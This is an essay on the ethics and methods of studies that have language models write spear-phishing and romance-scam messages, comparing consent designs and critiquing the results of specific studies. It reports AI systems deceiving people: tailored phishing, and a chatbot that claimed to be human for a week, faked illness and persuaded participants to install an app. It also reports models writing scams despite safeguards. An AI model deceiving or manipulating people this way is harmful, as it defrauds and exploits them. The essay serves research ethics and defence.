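# The ethics of producing attack content to measure language models' capacity for social engineering

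## Why researchers write working scam messages, and the rules that apply

Social engineering means deceiving people into acting against their interest, rather than breaking into a machine. A familiar form is phishing, in which a fraudulent message, usually an e-mail, asks the recipient to open a link or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient using personal information, such as an employer or a current project. Tailoring used to take a person's time, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it at almost no cost. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that writing phishing text was one of the main uses attackers made of models.

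It is hard to judge how dangerous a particular model is at social engineering, because its text does not show whether people will believe it. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working adults in the US rate simulated phishing e-mails written by a model and explain their ratings. Participants commented on urgency 82 times, counting it in the message's favour 43 times and against it 39 times. Of 62 comments on the channel, 58 were negative, often because participants expected a real request of that kind to come by chat or telephone. Someone who read only the e-mail could not know which channel a given office uses.

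Having another model judge the messages does not solve the problem either, because a model can recognise a phishing message that still fools people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, gave 20 phishing e-mails to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recognised every one, including some that had already fooled human targets.

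So evaluators have models write attack content (messages, scripts, prompts or software that would work in a real scam) and then test it on people. The practice has grown quickly. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on model-written phishing from 2018 to mid-2025, includes 44 studies, 24 of them from 2024 alone. Some of the 44 deal only with detection, but that work also requires examples of attacks.

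### A typical study, step by step

The study by Heiding and colleagues is a useful one to follow because it runs through the whole sequence, from recruitment to publication.

Researchers recruited volunteers through flyers on university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation of the same size. People who signed up read a detailed description of the project. It said the team would use their background information to send them targeted marketing e-mails, but it did not mention phishing or that the team would track whether they opened a link. The first ethical questions are what volunteers have to know before agreeing and whether a small payment is fair return for being deceived.

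Participants gave their affiliation and field, and a model-driven search tool then looked up more personal information on public web pages and compiled a profile of each person. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and inaccurate in 4%. A person can agree to take part in a study without expecting such a profile, which may also name colleagues who agreed to nothing. Francia and colleagues faced the same issue because they asked each participant for a coworker's first name and a shared project. They treated the coworker's name as a third party's personal data and told participants not to enter anything confidential. The question of how much a study may gather, and about whom, arises before anyone is deceived.

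The team then randomly assigned its 101 participants to four groups. One received an ordinary scam e-mail, another a message written by human experts, the third messages written by a model alone, and the last messages written by a model and corrected by a person. From this point on, the researchers had working attack content. Commercial models have safeguards, which are training and filters that should make them refuse harmful requests. If a model writes the scam anyway, the researcher has found a weakness that the provider, the company that develops or serves the model, might want to fix. People disagree about whether the researcher has a duty to report it to the provider.

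Studies differ most in how they deliver the messages. Heiding and colleagues sent theirs to real inboxes. Francia and colleagues showed theirs inside an online survey, with no live links. They reasoned that a field experiment using coworkers' names and shared projects would mean sending highly personal deceptions into real workplaces. Other teams have run large workplace tests. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written with human-written phishing across roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) started with only e-mail addresses, collected personal information through web searches and tested 7,700 people. Personalised messages had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. An e-mail sent to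 a working inbox can also affect people outside the sample, such as the help desk staff who handle complaints or the colleague whose name the message uses.

Heiding and colleagues measured success by giving each recipient a unique link and logging who opened it. The click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message, was 12% for the ordinary scam, 54% for the human experts, 54% for the model alone and 56% for the model with human help. (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the later journal version, has the same figures.) Each group had about 25 people, so the gap between 54% and 56% is smaller than one person's click, but all three rates are clearly above 12%. Such a log is also a list of people who fell for a scam. In a workplace study, the employer might well want to see it, so the researchers have to decide beforehand who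 is allowed to.

Afterwards, researchers debrief the participants, telling them what was done to them and why. Heiding and colleagues gave a full debriefing, with advice on resisting phishing and cleaning up one's traces online, and concluded that everyone who took part had benefited. The participants might disagree with the researchers about whether a later explanation makes up for the deception and whether the lesson was worth having.

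Finally, the team may report its findings to those who can act on them, especially model providers and e-mail companies, and it publishes the study. Other scientists need enough detail to check the work, but the same detail could help a scammer. As a compromise, Francia and colleagues published a version of their prompt with placeholders and withheld participants' data and any message tied to a real workplace.

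### What an ethics board may weigh

At a university, many of these questions go first to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people, which many countries call a research ethics committee. American IRBs work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. The Department of Health and Human Services gives the rule's wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

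An IRB has at least five members. One must come from outside the sciences and one from outside the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing. It can consult outside specialists, but they cannot vote.

The rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a company testing its own model with its own money may fall outside it. The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Sending someone a test scam and logging the response is plainly interaction, but an IRB would have nothing to review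 if a model only wrote a thousand scams to invented people, however well the scams might work. An employer's routine phishing drill is not research under the regulation unless someone designs it to contribute to general knowledge.

When a study falls under its review, the board checks, among other things, that risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows, that subjects are selected fairly, and that their privacy is adequately protected. Much of the review depends on whether the study counts as minimal risk, meaning that any harm or discomfort is no greater than that of daily life or routine tests. Phishing researchers can argue that their studies meet this standard because phishing is part of daily life. In the study by Francia and colleagues, only 2.2% of participants said they had never received a phishing message. The argument is stronger for a clumsy mass mailing than for a message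 built from a search of the recipient's own colleagues and projects, since few people receive such a tailored message in an ordinary week.

The board must also find that risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained. Under the Common Rule, the IRB should not count the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings as research risks, and this is the limit that matters most for attack content. The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy, and it is understandable that ethics boards should not reject sociology studies for their politics. But someone who reads a paper on phishing and then defrauds a pensioner is also applying its findings. The Justice Department's version of the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, contains the same limit.

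When an IRB reviews a phishing study, it counts the value of the knowledge as a benefit but does not count later misuse of that knowledge as a risk. IRB approval therefore means that a board found the treatment of participants acceptable, but it is not evidence that anyone weighed the danger of publishing.

SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on research with human subjects, has argued for a somewhat wider view. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, it recommends that IRBs identify and minimise risks to living people whom the research is likely to expose to harm, even if they are not subjects. That would include the coworker whose name appears in a test message. It is harder to apply to the victims of a future scammer, and because it is only a recommendation, it does not change the regulation's sentence on long-range effects.

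### Dual use and the Menlo principles

The IRB leaves out the danger of dual use, which means that research can serve both defenders and attackers. In phishing research, this applies to the findings as well as the messages. Francia and colleagues found that the share of people who said they would open the link rose from 32%, when the model had only the recipient's workplace, to 43% when it also had the name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. A security trainer can use that result to teach staff that a familiar name does not prove a message is genuine, and a fraudster can use it to decide which details to look up. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They offered the figure as a reason to invest in defence, but it also gives attackers a financial reason to automate.

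Computer security has its own statement of ethics, which does ask about such things. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the writing of *The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It takes over three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document on which the Common Rule rests, and adds a fourth for research on information technology:

- Respect for persons: taking part is voluntary and follows from informed consent, and researchers also respect people who are not targets but feel the effects. An employee who receives a test scam without having agreed to anything has a complaint under this principle.
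- Beneficence: researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, keeping the harms small and the benefits large. A test link that opens a harmless survey page does better here than one that collects real passwords.
- Justice: the selection of subjects is fair, and no group carries more than its share of the burden. A team that tests its scams only on retired people, because they are easy to reach, would fall short.
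- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check the law, are open about methods and results, and answer for what they do. A team whose test message uses the name of a real bank should find out beforehand whether that is lawful, and say in the paper that it did so.

*The Menlo Report* is wider than the Common Rule in that it covers research that could harm people, whether or not they are research subjects. It therefore applies to the thousand scams to invented people, which no IRB would see. It lists malicious actors among the parties a researcher must consider, and warns that their use of published results can do harm that outweighs the intended benefit. The report recommends no enforcement mechanism, so its influence comes through bodies that have taken it up. One is USENIX, the association behind a leading security conference, which asks authors to start their ethics analysis from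 the report's four principles. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives practical advice on meeting that requirement, and its list of people whom a study may affect includes adversaries who might misuse the results.

The principles can also conflict. A large field test on unsuspecting employees may produce the knowledge that protects the most people, which is a reason to run it under beneficence, but each of those employees could object under respect for persons. Most of the argument about study design is about how to handle this conflict, which in practice means how to handle consent.

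### Four consent designs

Studies of this kind deal with consent in one of four ways.

| Design | What participants know beforehand | Phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed test | The messages they will see are simulated attacks | Francia and colleagues announced on the consent page that the messages were fictional and AI-written |
| Authorised deception | The researchers are withholding something about the study, and they agree to that | A volunteer accepts that the description of an e-mail study is incomplete and that the rest will come at the end |
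| Cover story | A purpose that is false or vague | Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect marketing e-mails |
| Waived consent | Nothing; a review body or an employer gives permission and nobody asks them | A university lets researchers send test scams to its staff |

Authorised deception differs from a cover story in what participants agree to, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave participants unaware of what is going on. Under authorised deception, participants know that they haven't been told everything and accept this. Participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues were given a cover story, which they wrongly believed was a full and accurate account.

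In the United States, the Common Rule exempts certain brief and harmless behavioural studies from most of its requirements. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. The investigator must also have no reason to think that participants will find the procedure offensive or embarrassing, which is hard to promise when the study tests who falls for a scam.

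Real studies do not always fit in one row. The 70 participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) agreed to judge the quality and suspiciousness of e-mails in a survey. They knew that some of the e-mails might be suspicious, but the researchers did not tell them that the study was about AI-generated phishing. This was a cover story, though it hid much less than an invitation to receive marketing would.

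It is often unclear whether a study had a waiver of consent. The security vendor Phishing Tackle describes the experiment by Czybik and colleagues as part of a partner university's existing phishing awareness programme, which the researchers coordinated with the university's data protection office, security team and administration. Getting permission from the institution instead of asking each recipient suggests that consent was waived. But an IRB can grant a waiver only under set conditions, and an employer's permission is not a waiver, even if employees would notice no difference.

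### Two views of testing

There are two views on whether participants should know what is being tested. One is that researchers have to test people unawares, because those who expect a trick read with a suspicion that few people bring to ordinary e-mail. Heiding and colleagues withheld the word "phishing" because they expected it to make participants suspicious and skew the results. The other view is that researchers should test only with disclosure or in simulation. Francia and colleagues did so, accepting that their figures cannot estimate how often people would click in real life. Their study deceived nobody and collected about eight judgements from each participant, with reasons for the strongest and weakest messages.

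This disagreement leads to five disputes. The first, over consent, is about when, if ever, a researcher may withhold a study's purpose, and what participants can demand afterwards. The second, over payment, is about whether a few dollars and a lesson in security are a fair return, especially for people whom a scam would hurt most. The third, over reporting, is about which companies must hear of a finding, and how soon. The fourth, over publication, is about how much of the attack content other scientists need to see. The fifth, over review, is about who should decide these questions, given that the board that can stop a study is instructed to disregard what strangers may later do with it.

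## The case for testing people who do not know it is a test

The case for covert testing starts from the claim that people read differently when they expect a trick, so an announced test measures only how well they spot a scam when they are looking for one. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had not been warned clicked on more phishing e-mails.

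Defenders need to know how often unsuspecting people click because those are the people they have to protect. A security office choosing between more training, better filters and tighter limits on what one stolen account can reach needs to know roughly how many staff will click in an ordinary week. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the Czybik team work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts, and how much to spend on preparing for this depends on how many. Francia and colleagues ran a disclosed survey in which participants said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete or report. Such a survey can rank messages but cannot establish how many people would click in an ordinary week. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany and colleagues gave a similar reason for their test on university staff, saying that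 earlier work had not compared AI-written and human-written messages in a real organisation on a large scale.

Fraudsters send scam messages every day without anyone's consent, and they can see which ones work. On this view, a ban on covert tests would spare hardly anyone from deception and would mainly keep defenders from learning what attackers already know. The harm to participants also looks small. The test link opens a harmless page, nobody loses money or a password, and the recipient soon finds out what happened. Someone likely to meet a real scam that month may even benefit from seeing a harmless version first.

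This is a strong argument, but it supports some study designs more than others, because deception does not always add the same realism and it harms some participants more than others.

### Recruits who expected marketing e-mails

The 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since its AI messages came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old. Its 101 volunteers expected targeted marketing e-mails. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, explains more fully that the researchers concealed both the click tracking and the use of false sender addresses. The team and the university's IRB decided together that the study would not be valid if participants knew about either. The debriefing disclosed both, along with the groups that the team had compared and how participants' public information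 exposed them to attack. The researchers also told participants that opening a link was not wrong, since legitimate e-mails contain many useful ones.

The click rates come from small groups. Three of 26 people (12%) clicked in the ordinary scam group, compared with 13 of 24 (54%) for the human experts, 14 of 26 (54%) for the automated AI and 14 of 25 (56%) for the AI with human help.

In 11 of the 24 expert-written e-mails, a formatting mistake extended the link over the last 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 recipients clicked, and only one mentioned the mistake when the researchers asked about the e-mail. A disclosed test would probably have missed this, because people who know that they are judging simulated attacks would be far more likely to notice such a link.

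The same mistake leaves the true click rate for the human experts' message uncertain. Of the 13 people who received the message as intended, only five clicked, or 38%. With so few people, the difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated AI performed on par with human experts. But the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 28 percentage points either way, so their data are also compatible with a large difference. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI researched each person's projects and colleagues and wrote each person a separate message, while the experts wrote their whole group a single message about an interdisciplinary project. The AI's individually researched messages did about as well as one good human template, and an expert who had done the same research might have done better.

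The 12% figure for ordinary scams is also a doubtful baseline. The control message advertised a paid workshop due to start on 1 February 2024, while the other messages in the study had application deadlines in November of that year. Some recipients may have ignored the control message because the date had passed. If so, the study's claim that the AI did 350% better than the control overstates the difference.

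They also report rapid progress since *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study led by Heiding that compared GPT-4 with human experts and with a combination of the two. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates in that study reached 44% for AI-written messages and 79% for the experts' messages. A year later, both rates were 54%. Human experts are unlikely to have become so much worse at deceiving people, so different recruits and different messages probably explain much of the change.

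The cover story may have introduced its own bias. Participants had signed up for a study and were waiting for e-mails that drew on their background, so they may have opened links more readily than they would in ordinary mail. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week, which the authors took as a sign that some participants rarely checked their e-mail and that the real rate was higher. Both effects are plausible, and they would skew the measured rate in opposite directions. The 54% figure comes from university recruits who expected mail from researchers, and nobody knows how far it is from the rate for the public.

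### Staff who knew that training was coming

Czybik and colleagues avoided the problem of volunteers by testing the workforce of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They had addresses for 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A web search found public information on 4,010 of them, so the other 3,731 could receive only generic messages.

Of the people with public information, 3,310 were due to receive a message that AI models tailored to them, and another 100 were due to receive one that a phishing researcher tailored by hand, with five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write. The remaining 600 received a generic message for comparison. The AI messages came from fairly small open models on the team's own hardware and cost about $0.03 each.

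The experiment was less covert than its size suggests because it ran inside the university's phishing awareness training. All staff first received a briefing e-mail with training material and instructions to delete suspicious messages and not to click on links, even if they suspected an exercise. The e-mail did not give the dates of the exercise. The test messages went out over two weeks, starting a week later. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise and gave advice on recognising phishing. One week after the last message, everyone received a debriefing that announced the end of the exercise and explained its purpose.

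The authors state in their ethics appendix that they did not obtain informed consent. The training was mandatory, and staff could not opt out beforehand or withdraw afterwards. Neither the university nor the authors' institute has an IRB, which the authors describe as common in Europe. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the study instead. The personnel council, an elected body that looks after working conditions, had approved the training and the decision to make it mandatory.

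The council also required click data to be anonymous, so that nobody could face reprisals for clicking. This made withdrawal impossible, because the researchers could not find a person's result to delete it. They defend the missing consent under the beneficence principle of *The Menlo Report*, arguing that generic test messages would have gone out anyway and that they had read every personalised message beforehand and removed four. They also say their design is one possible compromise and should not serve as a general template. Whether a council's approval can stand in for an employee's consent is a separate question.

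The authors' main finding is that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.9% for generic messages to 10.0%. Messages that the human researcher had personalised reached 24.2%. The comparison changes once the results are sorted by whether the recipient had public information online:

| Message | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | With public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
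| Personalised by AI | With public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic | With public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic | Without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

(The rate for AI personalisation is 10.4% here because the table divides by messages delivered, while the authors' 10.0% divides by messages sent.)

Most generic messages went to people with no public information about them, who clicked less. Among people with public information, the only ones to receive personalised messages, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. That effect is too large to be chance, but well short of a tripling. This comparison is also not entirely fair, because the messages differed in subject as well as in personalisation. One generic message imitated a password reset and closely followed earlier training e-mails, so staff may have recognised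 the type. The personalised ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and similar university business.

A person with seven minutes per target got more than twice the AI's click rate, which contradicts the 2024 finding that AI had caught up with experts. The AI models were weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this time the human wrote individually to each target, so either difference could explain the gap. Czybik and colleagues go too far when they treat the human rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, because nothing suggests that one researcher working under that time limit reached the limit of persuasion.

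The researchers have a better case for calling their AI click rate a lower bound for settings without a warning, because the staff had regular training and knew that a test was coming. The university let the test messages past its spam filter, which could have raised the click rate. But when the researchers exposed 3,949 of the messages to the filter, it flagged only one, so the exemption probably made little difference.

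A disclosed test could not have produced these rates or allowed a fair comparison with the university's own 2024 drills, in which 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. Yet the briefing also weakens the argument for complete secrecy, because all groups received the same warning and the differences between messages remained visible even if it lowered every rate. Researchers who only want to know which kind of message works better can tell people that a test will come in the next few weeks. Full secrecy helps only when they need to know the click rate itself.

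### What the click rate is for

The level matters when someone wants to know whether a scam pays. Heiding and colleagues built a simple model of this, in which a fraudster's expected profit on one message is

m × p × q − w × t − C

Here, with the paper's values in parentheses, m is the money from one successful scam ($136), p is the click rate, q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment (2.35% in the middle case), w is the hourly wage the fraudster could earn in an ordinary job ($34.55 for someone in the United States), t is the time spent on the message (one minute for the automated AI) and C is the cost of sending it and running the AI (five cents).

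At the 54% click rate from their experiment, a message brings in about $1.72 and costs 63 cents, most of it the fraudster's time, so the fraudster makes roughly $66 an hour more than an honest job would pay. At the 10% rate from TU Braunschweig, the same message brings in 32 cents and the fraudster loses about $18 an hour. For someone on the global average wage, which the authors put at $2.25, the two rates yield profits of about $98 and $14 an hour.

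Whether AI phishing attracts people with good alternatives depends on whether the true click rate is nearer 10% or 54%, and asking people what they would do cannot settle that. This is a good reason to think defenders need real rates. But an experiment with a harmless link ends at the click, so it cannot measure q, the share of clicks that pay. The values used for q come from legitimate marketing and range from 0.6% to 7.9%. The highest is 13 times the lowest, while a 54% click rate is 5.4 times a 10% one. Even a very realistic test of clicking therefore does not reduce the larger uncertainty about profit.

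### A week of conversation with an undisclosed AI

A test e-mail takes a few seconds of someone's day, but some scams take weeks, and testing those requires a longer deception. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond with a victim by text and then steers them into a fake investment.

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks and told them that the study examined "online communication and relationship-building". Each volunteer would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, in text only, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers did not disclose that one of the partners was an AI. Participants agreed to let the researchers record, anonymise and analyse their chats, and they could withdraw at any time. The paper describes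 the design as authorised deception and reports that participants understood that the team could not disclose some elements in advance, but the summary of their instructions in the appendix contains no such notice.

Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The AI, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, claimed to be human if a participant asked. On the fourth day, it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam.

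Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Ten of these (46%) did what the AI asked, and four (18%) did what the human asked. In a questionnaire, participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007), and they had sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

One result of the study supports the argument from realism. During the week, some participants suspected that their AI partner was not human, but nearly all of them decided that it was. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. They attribute this to hindsight bias. Whatever the cause, participants judged the same chats differently once they knew what to look for. A disclosed test could have measured how well people detect an AI, but it could hardly have measured how much they come to trust one they believe is a person.

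The difference between the 46% who complied with the AI and the 18% who complied with the human is less certain than it looks. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but report no test. By the usual exact test for paired answers, it would pass the 5% threshold only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The human also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI gave different reasons for recommending a productivity app, which it had already mentioned two days earlier. Some of the difference may therefore come from the apps and how they were introduced.

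The abstract says that the AI outperformed "human operators", which in a paper about scam compounds suggests professional scammers, but the human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. The authors acknowledge this and expect real scammers to do better. They say less about the fact that the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. A participant who installed the app was doing a favour for someone whom a university had vouched for, which is very different from obeying a stranger who has sent an unexpected text. The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a person for a week and win people's confidence, but it provides little evidence of how many of them a real scammer could have robbed.

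### Distress monitoring and the cost to participants

Gressel and colleagues took precautions that an e-mail test would not need. They screened volunteers for acute distress before enrolling them. During the week, software scanned messages in both directions for words that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. The human partners had to report any discomfort to a supervisor.

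Staff classified alerts as mild, moderate or severe. Under the protocol, they would pause both chats after a moderate alert and phone the participant the same day to offer withdrawal. After a severe one, they would end the session immediately and refer the participant to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a high-risk case before data collection began. The paper reports that no distress events occurred and that the ten people who dropped out left for lack of time or interest.

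These rules cover the week of chatting, but the most painful moment may well have come afterwards. One participant wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", and another called the AI's company "almost addictive". The debriefing message invited questions and explained why the researchers had used deception, but they describe no later check on how participants were feeling.

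The ethics board had accepted the study as minimal risk partly because people who exchange messages online can never be certain who is at the other end. That reasoning is fair for a brief exchange with a stranger, but less convincing when participants spend a week confiding in a partner supplied by a university. The claim that deception does participants little harm applies to sending them a harmless link, not to drawing them into a false friendship.

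For test e-mails, the claim is more plausible, although the evidence is thin. Heiding and colleagues report that no participant criticised the study and that several wrote to say they had enjoyed it or felt more secure, but people who feel foolish may prefer not to write. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked to fill in a survey, but only 19 of 498 completed it. Its questions were about the message and the reasons for clicking, so even if everyone had answered, the results would not have shown whether anyone was upset afterwards.

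### What criminals already do

Gressel and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether criminals already run these experiments. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the syndicates had forced to work as scammers. The researchers asked about AI in more detail from late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, routinely to polish messages, translate them or draft replies from the chat history.

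Criminals are deceiving people with AI-written text on a large scale. But the researchers heard of no operation that had handed the whole trust-building stage to an AI. Insiders explained that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. The abstract describes 87% of scam labour as ready for automation, but that share comes from the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. As far as the interviews show, the syndicates had not yet tried having an AI conduct a relationship alone for a week, which is what the researchers tested.

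The 2024 phishing experiment raised the same doubt. A reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary of the experiment on the web forum LessWrong, wondered why there was no news of scammers fully exploiting the method. The reply was that it was only a matter of time, and that defenders could hopefully use their head start. Model providers have since confirmed in their abuse reports that attackers commonly use models to write phishing text, so the claim is now much stronger for e-mail than for automated relationships.

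Getting ahead of criminals is a good reason to study an attack early, but researchers who give this reason cannot also argue that criminals are already using the attack. If criminals are not yet using it, the researchers may be the first to deceive anyone in this way. They then cannot say that their participants would have faced the same deception anyway, so the value of the knowledge alone has to justify it.

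## The case for disclosed and simulated tests

Most decisions based on this research are choices between options. A company about to release a model wants to know whether it deceives people better than the models already available, and a security trainer wants to know which kinds of message to show staff. Neither needs the exact share of people who would click in an ordinary week. A survey that makes every participant more suspicious can still show which of two messages is more convincing, because the added suspicion affects responses to both.

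If a comparison is enough, researchers have much less reason to deceive anyone or to send anything to a working inbox. Volunteers who know the purpose can also each judge a whole series of messages and explain their choices, whereas a covert test usually records only whether each person clicked.

Disclosed and simulated tests are also faster. By the time a university has approved a field experiment and the researchers have run it and published the results, newer models have usually replaced the one they tested. A survey is quicker to repeat, and a simulation without human participants can run as soon as a model comes out.

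### A survey that disclosed its purpose

The 2026 e-mail survey by Francia and colleagues is the fullest example of disclosure. On the consent page, the researchers told participants that the messages were fictional and AI-written, named the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and mentioned the privacy risk of keeping digital records. They also gave a three-year retention period and allowed anyone to withdraw without penalty. They saw no need for a debriefing because they had hidden nothing.

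Each participant read two messages at each of four levels of personal detail, in random order, and rated how convincing each one was.

| What the model knew | Convincingness (0 to 100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The researchers estimate that a given participant's odds of choosing to open the link (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 2.3 times as high at the top level as at the bottom, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.4. The raw percentages give a ratio of only 1.6 because they combine trusting and wary people. The two middle levels did not differ clearly from the lowest on click intention.

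The survey also recorded what people said they would do instead of opening the link, which a click log would miss. Among these answers, the share choosing to report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while the share choosing to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a security team will hear less about the most carefully targeted attacks.

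Participants' comments help explain why personal detail sometimes backfires. Of 329 comments about such detail, 109 were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or too vague. One message told a participant to bring lesson plans, which that participant never writes. Only the message's target can notice such a mistake.

Disclosure did not remove every risk. GPT-4o wrote the messages during the survey, and the study had no documented step for screening them before participants read them. The researchers also recognised that someone might later remember a fictional message about a real coworker as genuine. Both risks are minor compared with those of sending the same messages to real workplaces.

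### Studies that held something back

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, researchers collected the public Instagram posts of 200 people and used five models to turn them into 17,916 phishing e-mails. Sending the e-mails to those people would have been the most direct test, but the researchers judged that this raised substantial ethical concerns, so they measured perceptions of the e-mails instead.

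They recruited 70 other people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and divided them into two groups. One group rated AI-written phishing e-mails, and the other rated real phishing e-mails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Both groups also rated legitimate e-mails. Everyone saw screenshots without working links or personal identifiers. On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), the AI-written phishing e-mails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing e-mails 4.44. The group that rated the AI-written e-mails found them slightly less suspicious than the legitimate ones, which it gave an average of 3.11.

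The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 is large, but some of it probably comes from the choice of messages. The database contains only phishing e-mails that somebody reported, so those that fooled every recipient are missing. The genuine e-mails came from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office mail can look odd out of context. Participants were also reading scams written for someone else, so they could judge whether an e-mail looked personal but not whether its details were right. Wrong details were why many messages failed in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

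The researchers sent nothing to the 200 Instagram users, but they used those users' posts to produce thousands of scams tailored to them. They defended this by saying that the posts were public. A study can treat its participants well and still use material from people who never agreed to take part.

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; latest version August 2026) compared text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students. Twenty-five people supplied details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. Each later received 12 printed messages, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would intend to click.

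Participants placed 28.0% of the GPT-4 messages and 21.3% of the students' messages above that point. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, so the study does not show which source was more convincing. The students were novices who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, so even a clear win for GPT-4 would have been weak evidence of how it compares with professional scammers. The topic of the message made a clearer difference. Participants would have clicked on 38% of the messages about work, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

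The recruits knew that they would evaluate messages created for them, but did not learn until later that the messages were simulated phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also withheld part of its purpose. The claim that such tests deceive nobody is therefore fully true only of the e-mail survey, although a printed text message on a table can hardly do as much harm as a live one.

In a statement on dual use, Francia and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their text-message procedure to improve deceptive messages or automate targeting. They want to limit automated versions to authorised work, with informed consent, access controls and a review of what the model writes. The concern is reasonable, because a list of messages ranked by how well they persuade would be useful to a scammer. Disclosure protects the participants but not the people whom someone might later target with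 the most persuasive messages.

### Tests in which a model plays the victim

Researchers can also run tests without human participants. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) points out that experiments on people are expensive and slow, and can cover only a limited range of attacks.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tested its Llama 3 models on simulated victims. A model invented the victims, giving each an occupation, interests and a cultural background, and a model then played each one. The model under test tried in conversation to persuade the victim to take a harmful step, such as installing malware or revealing company secrets. A judge model scored 250 test cases for each model. Meta's team concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to present a greater risk than the alternatives already available. Because this conclusion only compares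 models, it did not require a real click rate.

To check the judge, four people rated ten conversations from each of five models without knowing which model was which. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of that agreement was probably easy to reach, since the human raters gave the weakest model 1.53 out of 5 and GPT-4 Turbo about 2.90, and almost any judge would rank those two correctly. The check supports using a model to grade persuasive technique, but it cannot validate the simulated victim, because the raters read the conversations rather than facing the attacker themselves. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

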